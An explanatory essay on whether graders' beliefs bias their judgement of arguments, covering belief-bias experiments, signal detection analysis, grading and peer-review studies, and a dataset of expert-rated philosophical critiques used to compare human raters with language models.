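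In the first experiment, 24 students each judged four syllogisms, one of each type, on four topics. The premises appeared in passages of about 80 words that read like news reports. The researchers told the students to assume the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage who said yes in this experiment and two later ones.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
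|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. Students did better in the later experiments, but still accepted about two-thirds of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions. The accepting grader faces the same kind of argument when he reads the step to equal blame. When the rejecting grader reads the step to the duty to donate, she is like the students who saw a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, between 38 and 54 per cent of whom rejected it.

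Evans and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. In the second experiment, one group saw only the premises, without the passage, and was just as biased. In the third, the researchers stressed logical necessity more, but students were still right only 43 per cent of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97 per cent when they agreed.

The researchers also asked most of the students to explain their answers. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 such students who accepted the valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Those who rejected it may not have considered how the premises fit together, although Evans and colleagues warn that some explanations could be rationalisations. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, and accepting one hardly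 predicted accepting the other, so the students did not divide neatly into logical and biased groups.

Belief affected students' judgments of invalid arguments more than their judgments of valid ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may uncritically accept a conclusion they like and check the logic only when they dislike it, the uneven scrutiny discussed in the previous section. But they also point out a possible flaw in their materials. People who rated the conclusions beforehand put the believable ones near the top of a seven-point scale, but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so students had a stronger reason to accept the believable conclusions than to reject the unbelievable ones.

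### Poor discrimination or a lower bar

A grader could favour conclusions she likes in two ways. She might be worse at telling good inferences from bad ones when she likes the conclusion, or she might tell them apart equally well but accept weaker ones. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to distinguish these possibilities.

The theory assumes that every inference gives the grader some impression of strength, and that she accepts it if the impression is above a certain bar. Good inferences seem stronger on average, but some bad ones seem stronger than some good ones. Let H be the share of good inferences she accepts and F the share of bad ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Her discrimination, d′, and her bar, C, are

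d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

*Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) illustrates the formulas with three imaginary people. The table uses the numbers for two of them to describe one grader marking two sets of essays. A higher d′ means the grader is better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and a higher C means she is stricter with both.

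| Essays | Good inferences accepted | Bad inferences accepted | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion she likes | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Conclusion she dislikes | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

If each set contains equal numbers of good and bad inferences, the grader is right 70 per cent of the time on both sets. But students she disagrees with lose credit for twice as many of their good inferences as students she agrees with.

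A grader who holds unwelcome essays to a higher standard also marks down inferences that have nothing wrong with them. This is worse than the uneven scrutiny in the previous section, where graders took marks off only for real flaws, and Kelly's defence of looking harder at unwelcome arguments doesn't cover it.

### Which of the two is belief bias?

In the second experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 20 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 49 when it was unbelievable. Believable conclusions may have made the students worse at logic, or they may only have lowered the students' bar for accepting an argument, which can shrink the gap without affecting how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. If the grader in the table lowered her bar until she accepted 95 per cent of good inferences, she would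 accept 71 per cent of bad ones. The gap would fall from 40 points to 24, while her d′ stayed at 1.09.

According to the summary in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Dube, Rotello and Heit showed in 2010 that the usual statistical analysis of belief bias was inappropriate and that a signal detection analysis led to a different conclusion. On their account, a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid, but doesn't change how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

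The simple formula for d′ assumes that valid arguments vary in apparent strength as much as invalid ones do. If they don't, moving the bar can also change d′. Applied to the overall percentages in Evans and colleagues' second experiment, the formula gives 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. This suggests a real difference in discrimination, but a shift in the bar could also contribute to the gap. Dube and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the confident acceptances shows what H and F would be with a higher bar, and repeating this at several levels of confidence traces a curve. If believable and unbelievable arguments lie on the same curve, people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases. Critics replied that the curve has a different shape when people simply answer "valid" or "invalid",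 as they do in most experiments, and that this shape fits an older theory.

A third possibility is that a believable conclusion makes the argument itself seem stronger. This is hard to tell apart from a lower bar, because people accept more arguments either way. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, separated the two by giving some people only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. If believable arguments seemed stronger, people who saw nothing else should have adjusted their bar to match, and the bias should have disappeared. The bias was as large as when people saw both kinds, which supports a lower bar.

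*The neural correlates of belief bias* also describes experiments by Trippas and colleagues that complicate this conclusion. In these too, belief consistently changed how readily people accepted arguments, but it also affected accuracy when people with higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms. Those conditions resemble a teacher marking an essay more closely than a student's quick judgement about cigarettes does.

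### One-sentence arguments

Few arguments in essays are syllogisms, and a person's belief bias in judging syllogisms may not carry over to other arguments. Wolfe and Kurby cite a study by Thompson and Evans in which the size of a person's belief bias in formal reasoning did not predict its size in informal reasoning.

Wolfe and Kurby's experiments used one-sentence arguments, each with a claim and a reason, about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and whether television violence causes real violence. An acceptable argument was that spanking is ineffective because parents who spank young children end up having to do it just as often later. A flawed one was that television violence causes real violence because children often comment on violent shows while watching them. Students judged whether the reason supported the claim. Wolfe and Kurby call this "soundness", but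 it is closer to an inference score because the reasons were all acceptable in themselves.

The first experiment had 40 students, all of whom had expressed firm beliefs about both spanking and television violence in an earlier survey. They distinguished good arguments from flawed ones about equally well whether or not they believed the claim, but they accepted both kinds more readily when they agreed with it. With other effects set aside, the match between belief and claim accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in their threshold for accepting arguments about spanking and 17 per cent for television violence.

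In the second experiment, with 118 students, Wolfe and Kurby added people with neutral beliefs to test whether strong views interfere with reasoning. The neutral students were no better than the others at telling acceptable arguments from flawed ones. The more firmly students believed in spanking, the lower their standard for accepting arguments in its favour (a correlation of −0.42) and the higher their standard for accepting arguments against it (0.24). The correlations for television violence were weaker, at −0.30 and 0.14, and the second could easily be due to chance.

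The third experiment tested whether better reasoners are less biased. Its 173 students also answered 18 questions from the Law School Admission Test. Students with higher scores discriminated better, but their beliefs shifted their threshold just as much. Wolfe and Kurby also compared students by how well they discriminated on the arguments themselves. In the second and third experiments, students who discriminated better were less biased about arguments in favour of spanking, but not about the other three kinds.

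The evidence that belief shifts people's threshold for accepting an argument is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't affect discrimination, their ability to tell acceptable arguments from flawed ones. Each student judged only five acceptable and five flawed sentences on each side of each topic, so individual discrimination scores were imprecise, and the experiments could have missed a small difference. The students were also not very good at the task. In the first experiment, their average d′ for arguments that television violence causes real violence was 0.45. Someone with that d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting would accept about 59 per cent of the acceptable arguments and 41 per cent of the flawed ones.

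### Everyday political arguments

In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) ran three experiments with short arguments like those people see on social media. Participants first rated how true they found eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. They then read one argument about each claim and rated the argument's quality. Good arguments gave strong evidence. In the first two experiments, bad arguments contained fallacies, such as restating the claim as a reason for itself or appealing to its popularity.

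People rated good arguments above bad ones, but they also preferred arguments they agreed with. Belief had a larger maximum effect than quality, roughly three times as large in the first experiment, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025). Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think those beliefs should count, so half of those in the second experiment rated the arguments first, but the order made no difference.

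Participants in the third experiment were almost evenly split between Democrats and Republicans. The experiment included "inconsistent" arguments, which mixed evidence for and against their conclusion. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, but had different conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version that ended with their own view. Since the evidence was nearly identical, differences in evidence quality can't explain this preference.

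Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, repeated the design with 152 Americans and published detailed figures. Participants rated claims from 1 to 7 and 75-word arguments from 1 to 6. Each extra point of agreement with an argument's conclusion raised its rating by about 0.325 points. The full effect of belief, from one end of the scale to the other, was therefore

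6 × 0.325 = 1.95 points

Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 points higher than inconsistent arguments, so the maximum effect of belief was about a third larger than the largest effect of quality. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a further replication, in which 112 people were told to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. The effect of belief was 1.2 points, and good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Both replications came from the original research group, but *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

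The maximum effect of belief is the gap in ratings between people who find a claim extremely true and people who find it extremely false. On the 2024 figures, two people one point either side of neutral would differ by only 0.65 points, less than the gap between a good argument and an inconsistent one. The effect of quality also depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. These experiments therefore show that strong disagreement can affect ratings more than a large difference in quality, but the ratio between the two effects would change with other arguments and other raters.

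It is less clear whether beliefs affect how well people tell good everyday arguments from bad ones. Neither replication found an effect, because belief moved the ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts. But Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), got different answers from the same data depending on how they analysed it. They found no effect with a model that treated the six-point ratings as evenly spaced. When they reduced each rating to "good" or "bad" and used signal detection theory, people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones rose with the strength of their beliefs. They had not expected this, because a believable conclusion sometimes makes people worse at judging syllogisms.

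The two analyses can disagree because they measure gaps differently. Suppose raters call 55 per cent of good arguments and 45 per cent of bad ones "good". The gap is 10 points and d′ is 0.25. If the figures are 95 and 85 per cent, the gap is still 10 points but d′ is 0.61. A pattern can therefore be flat on one measure and rise on the other. Reducing six ratings to two also loses information, so this is weak evidence that firm believers are better judges of arguments.

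One explanation for the bias is that when people agree with an argument, they fill it in from memory. A supporter of gun control who reads an argument for it might remember other evidence for the policy and count that in the argument's favour. An essay grader who did this would credit the student with premises she never wrote. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues checked this explanation with a surprise memory test. If it were right, people would more often "recognise" statements that agreed with their beliefs, including ones they had never seen. Belief did not affect memory in this way for all the arguments, so the researchers concluded that memory could not explain the bias. They add that letting prior beliefs influence a rating is not necessarily irrational, for reasons like those in the previous section.

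### Political syllogisms

People can reasonably disagree about how good a political argument is, but not about whether a syllogism is valid. *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) therefore used syllogisms with political conclusions. In one, a judge believes that people may end the life of any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end its life. Her conclusion doesn't follow, because her first belief covers only living things that are not persons.

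The first study had 924 participants, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative and then judged 16 syllogisms. They were right 73 per cent of the time. Each step towards the conservative end multiplied the odds of accepting a conservative conclusion, relative to a liberal one, by about 1.5. The effect was about the same for valid and invalid arguments, as we would expect if beliefs shift the threshold for accepting an argument. Liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting invalid arguments for the other side's conclusions.

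The second study, with 1,489 people, began with a short lesson in logic. Participants judged four practice arguments, learning the right answer after each one, and then judged four political arguments in more conversational language. They got only 53 per cent of the political arguments right, little better than guessing. The bias remained after these few minutes of instruction, but everyone took the lesson, so the study can't show whether it reduced the bias.

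In the third study, 1,109 people from a nationally representative sample judged the same four arguments and got 56 per cent right. The bias was weaker this time. More conservative participants gave conservative conclusions higher ratings, but ratings of liberal conclusions hardly varied with the rater's politics. Gampa and colleagues call their effects modest and warn against using the results to decide which side is more biased, because the conservative and liberal conclusions were probably not equally divisive.

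### From short arguments to essays

These experiments make it doubtful that a grader can keep her views from influencing her marks just by asking whether a step follows. Evans, Gampa, Wolfe and their colleagues all asked people to judge only the link between the reasons and the conclusion, and people's beliefs still affected their answers. The raters of everyday arguments gave something closer to an overall mark, so their preferences may partly reflect views about which evidence is true or important.

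Grading an essay step by step would not cancel out the effect of a grader's lower bar for conclusions they like. Random mistakes would give some steps too much credit and others too little, leaving the total roughly right, but the mistakes caused by a lower bar all go in the same direction. Suppose an essay contains ten good inferences worth one mark each, all leading to claims that one grader likes and another dislikes. At the acceptance rates in the signal detection table, the first grader would award eight marks on average and the second six. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because many steps in an essay lead to claims that both graders accept.

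We can't predict from the size of the bias in these studies how many marks a real essay would lose. The researchers chose divisive topics, and their good and bad arguments often differed more obviously than two competent student essays do. When essays are closer in quality, the grader's views could more easily affect which one gets the higher mark. But an essay gives a grader far more evidence of its quality than a single sentence or a 75-word paragraph does, and the grader may have clear criteria and time to reread it.

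The raters were also students or members of the public, with no training in marking and nothing at stake. Experts may be just as prone to bias, since Wolfe and Kurby's better reasoners were not less biased, and in Trippas and colleagues' experiments belief affected both how accurately more able people judged arguments and how readily they accepted them. But nobody in these studies had practised separating the quality of an argument from their own opinion over hundreds of essays. Wolfe and Kurby tested only undergraduates' reasoning ability, and they suggest that people with more advanced skills, such as graduate students, might not show the bias.

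## Do teachers, examiners and reviewers mark down conclusions they reject?

Unlike most participants in belief-bias experiments, teachers and journal reviewers judge other people's work as part of their job. Researchers have mostly studied teachers by searching university records for links between grades and politics. They have studied reviewers by asking different people to judge versions of the same paper that report different findings.

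### Liberal and conservative students

In the United States, the usual worry is that left-wing professors mark down conservative students. According to al-Gharbi (2019), academics on the left outnumber those on the right by roughly ten to one in social research fields. Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, see no reason to think social scientists are immune to the biases of group loyalty, and argue that such political uniformity makes these biases worse. They write about research, but their argument would apply to marking too.

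Kemmelmeier, Danielson and Basten (2005), in *What's in a grade?*, followed 3,890 students who entered a large public American university in the late 1990s. Before their first semester, the students placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The researchers compared their grades in business and economics with their grades in fields such as sociology, women's studies and cultural anthropology, where a conservative might expect to be least welcome. The analysis adjusted for admission test scores, sex, ethnicity and family background.

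In the sociology group, students' politics made no appreciable difference to their grades. In business and economics, conservatives got higher grades. Among students who took these courses every year, grades averaged 0.07 to 0.15 points higher for each step towards the conservative end of the political scale, depending on the year. A conservative would therefore average 0.15 to 0.29 points more than a liberal, two steps away. On the usual American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a B and a B-plus differ by about 0.3.

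Differences in general ability that the test scores missed can't explain why conservatives got higher grades in business and economics. Among students who took both kinds of course in the same year, politics predicted grades in business and economics but not in the sociology group. Kemmelmeier and colleagues also report that, for students who kept taking both kinds, the gap in business and economics grew to about one and a half letter grades by the end of college. That figure is weak evidence because only nine students took both kinds in all four years.

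Some other studies found a disadvantage for conservative attitudes. Kemmelmeier and colleagues describe two in which students with more racist attitudes had lower averages if they majored in fields like sociology. But those averages included courses outside the major, and the studies did not adjust for test scores. *Is Collegiate Political Correctness Fake News?*, a summary from the American Educational Research Association, reports that the most liberal student would have an advantage of 0.16 points over the most conservative one, all else being equal, or about half the difference between a B and a B-plus. Robert Maranto, a co-author of the study, said that test scores and demographic variables mattered far more.

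### Why a gap in grades need not be bias

Conservative students may get better grades in economics because it interests them more and they work harder at it. Kemmelmeier told Inside Higher Ed that conservatives also tend to study fields where average grades are lower for everyone, so a conservative can be right that his liberal friends get higher marks even if no teacher has been unfair to him. Essays on one side of a question can also be worse on average. If most students who argue against the duty to donate have not read the replies to the objection that the duty is too demanding, a fair grader will give that side lower marks on average.

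Equal grades don't prove that graders are fair, because a student who expects a hostile grader may defend a view she doesn't hold or pick a safer topic.

*Partisan Grading* (Bar and Zussman, 2012) compared the grades given by Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university, using voter registration records to identify their party. It covered 59,874 grades from 27 Republicans and 390 Democrats. Republicans gave more grades at both ends of the scale, with 8.0 per cent A-plus and 6.2 per cent below C, compared with 3.5 and 4.0 per cent for Democrats. The paper also compared the grades that the same students received from professors of each party. Relative to white students' grades, Black students' grades were 0.22 points lower from Republican professors than from Democratic professors.

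These differences may come from teaching rather than marking. Democrats might, for example, spend more of their office hours helping weaker students, which would improve those students' work. Among students with the same test scores, Black students' grades averaged 0.27 points below white students' under Democratic professors and 0.42 points below under Republican ones. Even if marking explains all of the difference between these gaps, Republicans may have been too harsh on Black students, Democrats too generous, or both. Bar and Zussman say they cannot tell which without a benchmark for what the grades should have been.

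The two graders of the donation essay would pose the same problem. Suppose they mark the same large pile of essays. The grader who accepts the duty to donate gives essays in favour of it four marks more, on average, than essays against it, and the grader who rejects the duty gives them one mark more. Their views may well explain why the gaps differ. But if the essays in favour really are four marks better, only the grader who rejects the duty is biased, and if they are one mark better, only the grader who accepts it is.

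Bar and Zussman's results also don't directly show whether professors give higher grades to students who agree with them. The researchers knew each professor's party but not what any student had argued, and about 15 per cent of the grades were in the natural sciences, where party politics seldom comes up.

An experiment can avoid these problems by controlling what the graders read. The political scientist Mark Rom published one on partisan bias in grading with Paul Musgrave in 2015. Rom cites it in *A Liberal Polity* (2019) when he says that political bias is difficult to prove. He still believes that his discipline has a liberal bias. Conservative colleagues, but never liberal ones, have told him that they feel isolated because of their ideology. He suggests that political scientists should accept that the bias exists if conservatives fare worse in practice, or if bias is more likely than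 not.

Those standards may be reasonable for a profession deciding whether to change its habits, but the first is too loose for studying grades. By that standard, Kemmelmeier and colleagues' figures would be enough to conclude that economics departments are biased against liberals, even though a difference in interest could explain the figures equally well.

### The same method with different results

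In an experiment of this kind, reported in *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent a short paper to 75 people who had reviewed for a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned reviews. Behaviourists recommended rewarding children for good work. Their critics claimed that a child who gets prizes for an activity loses interest once the prizes stop.

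The paper described an invented experiment that tested this claim on preschool children solving puzzles. Every reviewer read the same introduction and method, but the results varied. In one version, the children who had received prizes stayed keen on puzzles afterwards, as behaviourists would hope. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph, so that these children lost interest. Other reviewers saw no results, or ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means "reject" and 6 means "accept".

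| Version | Rating of method | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results go against it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated the same method much higher when it produced a result they presumably liked. A preference for clear findings can't explain this, because the findings in the first two versions were equally clear.

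The last column shows how often reviewers noticed a mistake that Mahoney had missed. The paper described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Reviewers who read the unwelcome result were far more likely to catch the mistake. This looks like the uneven scrutiny that Kelly discusses, but the mixed versions don't fit that explanation. Fewer reviewers noticed the mistake when the discussion went against behaviourism than when it favoured it. Each version had only 12 to 14 reviewers, so a few people could account for some of these differences.

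The reviewers rated the presentation of the data at 2.6 when the result was unwelcome and 4.3 when it was welcome, although the graph had the same curves in both versions. If they had strong evidence that prizes do no harm, they had some reason to suspect a hidden flaw in a study that found the opposite, but that suspicion wouldn't justify a lower rating for presentation, because the graph was equally clear either way.

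A bigger weakness is that Mahoney had no group of critics of behaviourism, who should have preferred the opposite result. He also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. Without a group of critics, we can't be sure that the reviewers' views caused the gap, because almost any psychologist of the time might have found one result more credible. Koehler's finding that scientists gave higher ratings to reports they agreed with makes it more likely that the reviewers' views were the cause.

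Mahoney's reviewers also had trouble keeping their ratings separate. Among those who saw clear results, ratings of the method correlated with the final recommendation at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is proper, because a bad method is a good reason to reject a paper. But ratings of the method also correlated with ratings of the data, at 0.60, and Mahoney suspects a *halo effect*, in which one overall impression colours every rating. Giving graders a separate box for each inference and premise might not prevent this. A grader who dislikes premise 2 could also mark down the inference to the duty to donate, without noticing that she has penalised the premise twice.

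Later experiments have tested a related preference, for positive or statistically significant results. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Some read a report of a treatment that worked, and others read the same report with a finding of no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, rated the methods higher and found fewer errors. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* covers a more recent, preregistered experiment, which found a smaller preference for statistically significant results than earlier studies generally had.

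These experiments show that a paper's findings can change how experts rate a method they can examine directly, and that early estimates of such effects may be too high. The experiments don't measure whether reviewers favor conclusions they agree with, because a reviewer can prefer positive results without having any opinion about the treatment.

### Agreement effects and ordinary disagreement

Graders disagree about the same work even when they have no stake in its conclusion. *Bridging the Grade Gap*, which used marks from a large politics course, found that different graders can give widely varying marks to students with a similar grasp of the material, even under good marking practices. The graders interpret the same range of marks differently, so one might give a 70 to work that another would give a 60.

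Written criteria do not remove the problem. In a small case study, *Grading Bias in the Grading of Writing Assignments* (2025), two graders scored writing assignments on seven criteria and differed significantly on three: identifying concepts, organisation, and writing style and mechanics. These three criteria accounted for over 81 per cent of the difference in their overall scores. The study attributes the disagreement about concepts to one grader having information the other lacked, and the other two disagreements to taste.

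Mahoney's reviewers disagreed even more. Their agreement was 0.03 on the method and 0.30 on whether to publish, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). They had expected about 0.7 on both.

In his figures, the welcome result raised the rating of the method by 1.8 points. Ratings from reviewers who had read the same version had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of about 2.2 points. The effect was therefore roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large but smaller than the usual spread between reviewers.

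Suppose that marks from different graders for the same essay have a standard deviation of 5, and that graders give 2 marks more when they share its conclusion. If two graders mark an essay and only one agrees with it, the one who disagrees will still give the higher mark about 39 per cent of the time. An unusually strict grader is therefore a bigger risk to a student than one who rejects her conclusion. Across the hundreds of essays a department marks, however, the differences in strictness roughly cancel out, while the 2-mark advantage remains and always favours the same side.

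### Weighing the null results

Ordinary disagreement also makes an agreement effect easy to miss. Suppose researchers give one essay to two groups of graders, one that shares its conclusion and one that rejects it. If the effect is d standard deviations, a common rule of thumb says that, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

graders. An effect of 2 marks with a standard deviation of 5 gives d = 0.4, so each group would need 100 graders. An effect half that size would need 400. A null result from a few dozen graders therefore rules out only a large effect.

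Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. With 12 to 14 reviewers for each version, Mahoney could get a statistically significant result only if the gap was around 0.8 standard deviations or more. If the true effect was 0.4, he would have either missed it or overestimated it by a factor of about two. His experiment is therefore better evidence that reviewers' views affect their reviews than of the size of that effect.

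Kemmelmeier and colleagues studied thousands of students, so their null result for sociology and similar fields is strong evidence that professors in these fields don't heavily penalise conservatives in general. But a course grade is a poor measure of how a single essay was marked. A teacher might take half a grade point off every essay whose conclusion she rejects. If essays on contested questions make up a fifth of the course grade, and a conservative student defends a conclusion she rejects in half of them, his course grade falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 points. A gap that small would be hard to distinguish from zero.

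The teachers may also have been fairer than the reviewers. Mahoney's paper challenged a method that many of his reviewers probably used in their own work, whereas a student essay rarely challenges anything its grader has published. Taken together, the results most plausibly show that professional graders favour conclusions they share, but by less than Mahoney's figures suggest, and usually by less than two graders would differ anyway. For philosophy this is still a guess. In none of these studies did philosophers on both sides of a question mark the same essay, so Pryor's prediction that graders who disagree about a conclusion will agree on how well a student has argued for it remains untested by them.

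## How far do experts agree when they grade arguments instead of conclusions?

The closest thing to a test of Pryor's prediction comes from AI safety researchers who wanted to measure how well language models judge philosophical arguments, and so needed to know how well people judge them. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected arguments about ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety, and rated them by hand. The dataset is now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA).

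### Judging an argument in context

Cooper and colleagues call a question *conceptual* if nobody can check its answer and no accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Their main thesis is that arguments about such a question are easier to evaluate, and less subjectively, than answers to it. They think evaluating an argument is easier still if the grader sees the claims it responds to, and sometimes if she rates one quality at a time.

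Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob might object that when an action kills one person to save five, our verdict seems to depend on how that person dies as well as on how many people die. Or he might object that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of good. We can compare these objections without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The killing objection is more central. The infinity objection is easier to make rigorous because it relies less on intuition, but it is almost irrelevant if Alice was only discussing finite cases.

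Cooper and colleagues admit that the thesis is hard to justify in theory. They point out that few big philosophical debates have been settled, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is weak, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it works.

Each item in the dataset pairs a *position*, such as a short argument or a blog post, with a *critique* that tries to refute it. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions. Most positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 came from philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The raters could not see where a critique came from, though they could often guess. Rating a short critique took them 5 to 15 minutes.

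### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
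| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The product of strength and centrality measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. Raters imagine they found the position compelling before reading the critique, and a product of 0.25 means the critique should reduce their confidence by a quarter. Raters start the overall rating from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

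Cooper and colleagues use only the product of strength and centrality because raters can often divide the credit between the two in more than one way. One position in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Suppose a critic correctly objects that approval voting fails a test the critic calls essential, but the test is unimportant. One rater might call this a central but weak argument that approval voting is bad, while another might call it a strong argument for a minor point. If the first rater gives 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength, and the second does the reverse, both products are 0.1.

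Adding a failed point to a critique should not lower the product of its centrality and strength scores. Suppose a critic of the donation essay shows that the step to equal blame doesn't follow, and a rater thinks that losing this step would halve the essay's case. Centrality is then 0.5, strength is 1 and the product is 0.5. If the critic adds an unsuccessful attack on premise 2, centrality rises to 1, because the whole essay would have collapsed if both attacks had worked. Strength must then fall to 0.5 to keep the product at 0.5. The failed attack does lower the correctness score, but it doesn't count directly against the successful one, as it would in a mean of step scores.

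Other rules limit how much a rater's opinions can affect the scores. A critique that only expresses disagreement gets a low score, and an appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this", adds nothing to strength. A critique also gets little credit for a point that is *priced in*, meaning that anyone who holds the position already knows the point and holds the position anyway. But raters must not mark a critique down because they had already thought of it.

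### Two critiques with the same conclusion

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises never imply a claim about what someone ought to do. One position in the dataset is that this argument refutes their view.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and according to the position, both premises are factual. Three raters scored two critiques of the claim that the premises are factual. According to one, premise 1 already contains an "ought". According to the other, premise 2 does, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it.

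| Rating | "Premise 1 contains an ought" | "Premise 2 contains an ought" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to get from facts to an "ought", so an outcome grader would give them the same score, but the raters put them at opposite ends of the scale. Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody ought to do anything could accept it. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, missed this and rated the bad critique 0.9 overall.

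The raters may have agreed so closely because they only had to work out what two sentences mean, which didn't require an opinion about Bertie's duties.

### The agreement test

To find out how well raters agree in general, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four raters scored all of them, a fifth scored the first 43, and a sixth scored the first 23. At first, no rater saw the others' ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

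The researchers measured how far apart two sets of ratings were with a weighted average. For a reasonably clear critique it is

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

where each term stands for the gap between the two ratings on that item. Identical ratings have a distance of 0. The table shows distances from the average of everyone's final ratings, with the range across raters.

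| Ratings | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The first ratings already differed from the final average by at most about a tenth of the scale, and discussion roughly halved the largest differences. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the average includes each rater's own final ratings. With four raters, a rater's distance from the average of the other three is about a third larger than from the average of all four.

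Comparing individual raters avoids this problem. Cooper did most of the rating, and her colleagues' ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 for Oesterheld (209 critiques), 0.151 for Chi Nguyen (103) and 0.159 for Alexander Kastner (127). On the same three sets, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by 0.204 to 0.211. The experts therefore agreed with one another modestly more than the best model of the time agreed with them.

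Most of the large initial disagreements were about what a position or critique meant, or how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. A few were about whether a line of argument was right. Discussion narrowed nearly all of these disagreements to at most 0.3 between any two raters.

In one case, the raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. They were in the same position as the two graders of the donation essay, and the result matched Pryor's prediction. But this is a single case, and the raters had discussed it.

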